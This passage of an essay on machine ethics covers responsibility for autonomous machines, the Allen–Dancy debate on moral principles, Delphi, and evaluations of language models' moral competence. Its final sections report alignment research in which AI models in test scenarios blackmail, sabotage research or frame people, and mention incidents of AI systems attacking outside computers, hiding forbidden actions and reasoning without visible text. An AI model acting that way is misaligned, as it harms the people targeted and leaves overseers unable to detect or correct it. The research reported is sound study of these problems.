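Brophy's standard for explanations is also too generous. He accepts "sound confabulation", his term for a well-reasoned justification that the model produces after the decision and that may not reflect its cause. He thinks such justifications can help people find faults. They may reassure passengers, but an investigator needs to know what actually caused the bus to hit someone, and a convincing wrong explanation could delay finding that out.

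### Who answers for the machine

MikkiT, a forum commenter who had run an engineering department for over thirty years, thought that companies' lawyers and publicists would decide these matters, rather than engineers or philosophers, within limits that the courts set. Companies would ask them how a product affected legal liability, how to reduce it cheaply, and how public opinion would affect sales.

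Allen agreed that the courts would probably settle liability first. He repeated a question from Peter Norvig of Google, who asked whether manufacturers would get a reward or ten thousand lawsuits if half the cars on American highways drove themselves and annual deaths fell from about 42,000 to 31,000. Allen thought Norvig expected the lawsuits. MikkiT was right about who has power inside a company, but a lawyer who wants fewer lawsuits still needs an engineer to work out what the car should do.

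Allen also quoted a passage from *Moral Machines* that makes the engineer's cynicism look reasonable. He and Wallach predicted that companies would stress how hard it was to determine liability and encourage no-fault insurance. They might even promote a separate legal status for their machines, like that of corporations, to limit their own liability. Allen and Wallach answered such attempts to shift the blame by noting that hiring a contract killer is no defence to murder, even if the killer should have had better morals. The comparison works when someone intends the harm, but it helps less when many people built the machine and nobody intended harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems grow more complex, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that there is a growing "responsibility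 gap".

The commenter whom Allen's reply addresses only as "Ugo" is almost certainly Pagallo, of the University of Turin's law school, who describes in very similar words how robots of the same model come to behave differently. He distinguished judging a machine's conduct from blaming or praising the machine, two judgements that people often confuse. A robot soldier that uses disproportionate force does something bad, he wrote, and an underwater robot that repairs an oil rig does something good, but it would be meaningless to blame the first or praise the second. Pagallo also thought that because robots learn, the main moral issue might be how their owners train and manage them, more than who builds or sells them.

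He doubted that good design could prevent conflicts of values, since designers would disagree about the same things philosophers and policymakers do. Allen wasn't sure it could either.

Bryson argued for a firmer rule, that a human should always be legally and morally responsible for what a robot does. She also argued that it was unethical to build robots to which people would have obligations. Manufacturers could mass-produce the bodies and back up what each robot had learned, so that no robot would be irreplaceable. She complained that Allen had left out moral philosophy by not asking whether people should treat machines as moral agents, or as things they could wrong. Allen called this hyperbole and said such questions belonged to the science fiction he wanted to avoid.

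Bryson also asked what Allen thought of the Principles of Robotics, five rules from a working group of two British research councils, the EPSRC for engineering and the AHRC for the humanities. She wrote that they had been online since April 2010. That date is too early, since Winfield, in *The Ethical Roboticist*, dates their drafting to September 2010. Winfield (2011) announced their publication in a blog post of 6 May 2011.

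Allen had never heard of the principles. He guessed that they had "sunk without trace" because they wavered between the bland and the "establishment", although New Scientist had covered them that May. The first principle was that robots should not be designed mainly to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". Allen asked whether this exception allowed robots that assassinate terrorists. He also thought it pointless to ban the design of lethal robots for private use once armies had designed them. The third principle was that robots are products and that their designers should make them safe and secure. Allen replied that the designers of toasters should do the same.

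These are reasonable criticisms, but Allen did not discuss the principles that mattered most to his exchange with Bryson. The second is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and the fifth is that a person should have legal responsibility for each robot. The fourth is against deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, which is close to Coeckelbergh's concern. None of these principles rules out functional morality, because a company can build a car that takes account of an emergency and still pay for the damage when the car responds wrongly.

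Allen took a criticism from the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson "perhaps more seriously" than any other. Wallach recalled in the Carnegie Council interview that Johnson had asked why he and Allen concentrated on autonomy at all. Machines work alongside people, who often decide what the machines will do, so designers could improve the whole arrangement instead of only the machine. Allen said the book had dealt in some way with the other criticisms but not with this one. He did not go as far as Johnson, and still considered better machines a large part of the answer.

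Wallach gave a practical reason to agree with her. When a system fails, people often blame the human operator and propose giving the machine more autonomy. But more autonomy makes the machine harder for the operator to predict, which can lead to new failures.

Johnson's point also complicates Bryson's demand that a human always be responsible. That rule is easy to apply when one company builds a machine, runs it and keeps its records, but it will be harder when one company trains a model, another builds a product with it and a customer delegates a task to that product.

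## Whether a moral machine should follow principles

Allen's essay opened as though a moral machine would have to follow moral principles, and he called machines that could do so a remote prospect. Jonathan Dancy, the moral philosopher best known for defending particularism, objected in the forum that Allen had described the wrong task. He wrote that people want machines that respond appropriately to complicated and unfamiliar situations, and that requiring the machines to do this by following principles adds "a piece of optional theory" to the problem.

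Particularists hold that a feature that counts morally in one case may not count the same way in another. For example, the pleasure an action gives someone is usually a reason to do it, but if the pleasure comes from watching another person suffer, it is a reason not to. If many features vary in this way, no list of general principles can replace judgement about each case.

Dancy's own example was negligence. He wrote that there are no general criteria for it, yet people who understand the concept can recognize it in each case. He noted that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, leaves the question to the jury. Dancy thought there were also no rules for deciding, once the jury has found negligence, whether it was culpable and what the response should be.

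The law gives a little more guidance than this suggests. The same Restatement defines negligence as a failure to take reasonable care, and it lists the main factors to consider, such as how likely and how serious the harm was and how much trouble it would have been to prevent. Jurors still need judgement to weigh these factors.

Dancy did not expect a machine to copy everything about a wise person. A wise person regrets having to neglect one duty for a more important one, but a machine could do without regret if it chose the right option. He suggested that connectionist machines, now usually called neural networks, might learn from earlier cases much as children do under guidance. Engineers might then copy what one machine had learned into another, whereas people each have to learn for themselves.

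Copying has since become routine, because a company can run the same trained network, with the same faults, on thousands of computers. The comparison with children is harder to assess. Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, asked whether there could be a similar account of moral education for artificial agents. Adults tolerate a child's half-formed morality partly because they expect the child to grow up, and they have no such reason to be patient with a machine.

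### Theories for judging actions afterwards

Allen replied that his and Dancy's views might be closer than Dancy thought, and he quoted two sentences that had been cut from his draft during editing. In the draft, those sentences followed a comparison between ethical theory and physics for baseball outfielders. Nobody in the forum repeated the comparison, but its point was presumably that an outfielder runs to where the ball will land without solving any equations, even though physics explains the ball's path.

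Allen suggested that the main role of ethical theories may be to highlight "dimensions by which actions may be retroactively evaluated". One can ask afterwards whether an action increased well-being, showed good character, treated people with respect or followed a principle that everyone could will, even if the person who acted wasn't thinking about any of this at the time. Allen added that this made him sympathetic to some form of particularism. This view also fits the hybrid robot he had described in 2010, which reacts first and checks its reactions against principles later.

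Allen then quoted Dancy's own encyclopedia article on particularism, in which Dancy wrote that a particularist may say that a feature mattered in one case and so might matter in the next, but not that it must. Allen thought a rule of thumb such as "maximise overall well-being" could work this way, since it points to something worth checking and allows exceptions. He also agreed that no higher principle settles which rule wins when two conflict. Dancy answered that there was clearly middle ground.

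Part of their remaining disagreement was a misunderstanding. Dancy had written that "we have absolutely no idea how to do that" and that people should not be trying. Allen thought "that" meant building machines with subtle judgement, and replied that he was less pessimistic. Dancy explained that he had meant building machines that follow moral principles "in the right sort of way". He was warning that this was the wrong conception of the task, and had just proposed a way for machines to learn judgement. Allen admitted the mistake.

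### Go and the weighing of duties

Allen still wanted to know how far a more rule-bound system could get, which he considered a practical question. He compared the problem to programming a computer to play Go, which had proved much harder than programming one to play chess. The best Go programs of 2011 played at an advanced amateur level but could not match world-class players. Allen thought a moral machine might likewise be useful even if its methods could never bring it to the human level.

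In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its neural networks had learned from records of human games and then from games against itself, and the program combined their assessments of promising moves with a search through possible continuations. Computers could therefore match the subtle judgement of the best players, but only partly by following rules. Strong players often can't explain why a move is good, and DeepMind's engineers didn't have to explain it either, because they let the networks learn from cases, as Dancy had proposed for morality.

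AlphaGo shows that a machine can acquire judgement that nobody knows how to write down. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could play against itself a vast number of times and learn from every result. It could also surpass its human teachers, because the result of a game doesn't depend on their opinion of the moves. A machine that learns morality from people's verdicts has no such independent score, so it will learn their mistakes too. The comparison with Go also makes partial success look safer than it is. An amateur-level Go program only loses games, but a hospital's amateur-level moral program could harm patients, perhaps in cases that any nurse would find easy.

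Allen's second example is the work of the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson on medical ethics, where duties often conflict. If a patient refuses a treatment that would help, for instance, respecting the refusal conflicts with doing the patient good. Ethicists have well-known lists of such duties, one from W. D. Ross and another from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, but no agreed formula for ranking them. The Andersons started from human judgements about particular cases and used machine reasoning to infer how ethical experts weigh the duties. A program can then apply the inferred weighting to new cases.

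Allen found the Andersons' approach interesting as a way to approximate subtler human assessments, but he had doubts about their notion of expertise and their "rather thin representation" of the dilemmas. The second doubt is more damaging. If a case reaches the program as a short list of duties that each action would satisfy or violate, someone has already decided what matters in it, and Dancy thought that decision needed judgement. A particularist would also doubt that a weighting inferred from old cases must hold in the next one.

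### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI, named after Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, tried learning from cases on a much larger scale. In 2021 it put a system called Delphi online, where anyone could describe a situation and receive a moral verdict. Colin Allen and his postdoctoral colleague Brett Karlan wrote a critique of it, which he discussed in the 2022 Carnegie Council interview. (Wallach, introducing the subject, wrongly credited Delphi to OpenAI.)

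Delphi used the same general type of neural network as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on narrower data, including moral judgements they had collected from people. It gave one of 20 or 30 set answers, such as that an action was wrong or acceptable. Users quickly found that single words could mislead it. Delphi condemned someone for mashing potatoes "violently" to feed their children, but accepted genocide that would save a certain number of people. It also produced racist and sexist answers. Within weeks the developers added warnings that Delphi was a research experiment and was never intended as a serious moral adviser. Allen typed in a description of a project that puts a machine for moral verdicts on the internet, and easily got Delphi to call the project unacceptable.

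Allen thought the developers should have foreseen this, since users had provoked earlier chatbots into offensive replies. He also objected to their reasoning that only the bottom-up approach could work because philosophers had spent centuries on the top-down approach without success. They never considered a hybrid, which Allen had been recommending since 2000. He partly blamed philosophers for qualifying everything and leaving engineers without clear advice.

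Delphi is good evidence that a system can learn many human verdicts without learning what they depend on. It is weaker evidence for a hybrid, because more and better training might have corrected the mistake about the potatoes without any explicit principles.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that better predictions would not be enough for moral competence. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it mathematically competent. They think Delphi modelled common moral intuitions in a similar way.

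*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a paper in Nature, makes a related distinction between moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, and moral competence, which also requires basing them on morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote it with researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities. He told UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news service, that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and that this had led researchers to credit models with moral expertise. He thinks no existing test can justify that conclusion, and he does not believe current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

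May and his colleagues want testers to use new questions, since the old ones were probably in the models' training data. Testers should also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply. They should also change both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but not if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

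Competence in this sense is very close to what Dancy wanted, and it does not require a machine to follow principles. But the test requires general assumptions about what is relevant. A strict particularist could object that even the day of the week might matter, for instance if someone had promised to tell the truth on Mondays. Testers can reasonably reply that they are using Allen's rules of thumb, as long as they check each case for exceptions.

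Existing tests mostly measure a model's moral verdicts, which is easier than finding the reasons behind them. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey published by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in March 2026, examined 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, often from paid volunteers or experts. Only 33 asked the model to justify its verdict, and none investigated whether the justification was the real basis for it. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Seven used some version of the Moral Turing Test that Allen and his co-authors considered in 2000, and several of those reported that judges rated the models' moral reasoning at least as highly as people's.

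Snoswell and colleagues complain most about "moral packaging". With one possible exception, every paper they examined presented a short story from which the researchers had already removed the irrelevant facts. Snoswell's team compares this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. They also doubt that hard moral questions have a single correct answer to score against. They would instead ask whether a model stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, gives adequate and genuine reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

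Kilov and colleagues tested how much the presentation of a moral problem affects language models' responses. Six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 moral stories from earlier research, and 590 other people compared the responses in pairs without knowing which came from a machine. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of five questions, and four of the six did better at identifying the morally relevant features. The researchers then used 12 new stories that hid those features among irrelevant details. This time three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model, did significantly worse than lay people at identifying them, and none did significantly better.

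Unlike the old stories, the new ones were both unfamiliar and unpackaged, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The researchers also chose the best human response to each story, which made the standard harder to beat. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a high score on packaged stories would still be just as uninformative about newer models.

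In the second experiment, professional philosophers also answered, and the judges did not rate them significantly above lay people on any question. This bears on Allen's doubt about the Andersons' experts, because it may mean that moral philosophers have no special skill at such cases. But the judges were members of the public, who may not recognise expertise.

### Training with reasons

When a test shows that a model misses what matters, its developers have to decide what to teach it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared training on good actions with training that also gives the reasons for them, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in fictional situations where an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model did something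 of this kind 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved properly in situations like the tests, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples with an added instruction that encouraged Claude to think about its values, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI also behaved properly in these examples, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

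Another set of examples worked just as well as that larger set, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In these examples, a person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so they look quite unlike the tests. The model trained on them also misbehaved least overall in a broader audit. Training on cases like the tests had raised the test scores without improving the audit results as much, which is dangerous because better scores can hide a remaining problem.

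Anthropic's method for making the advice examples recalls Allen's cut sentences. Claude drafted an answer, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote it to fit. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%. The written principles served mainly to judge and correct responses after Claude had drafted them, and the corrected responses then trained the model's reactions. Allen had imagined a robot doing this with its own past actions and their real consequences, whereas Claude was revising advice in invented conversations.

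Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. This finding favours Allen's hybrid over a system like Delphi. It is also compatible with Dancy's view, since he never denied that there are reasons for acting one way in a particular case. The examples could have worked by drawing the model's attention to such reasons, without giving it rules that hold in every case.

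Someone also has to choose the principles. *Governing AI through character*, a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral views and disagreements into a portable principle, label or score. According to the study, this makes training and evaluation possible but also decides which disagreements still count. For example, Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse a harmful request, but the company classes some other kinds of disagreement as misalignment. A good result on Anthropic's tests therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic chose its principles well.

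It is also unclear how far such training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and that gains from such documents survived later training. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, with a different model, training on documents about well-behaved AIs produced scores not substantially different from training on documents about badly behaved ones on more realistic conversations and tasks. The two studies used different documents and tests, so both results may be right, but a method that depends so much on such details is hard to rely on.

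Anthropic's own researchers have also become cautious. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other systems had attacked outside computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's statement does not contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who had shown that some kinds of training generalise better than others and had warned that their tests could not rule out serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

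Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes moral competence harder to establish, because people who read only the model's text will have even more trouble catching the after-the-fact justifications that Brophy was willing to accept. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that examine the activity inside the network directly.
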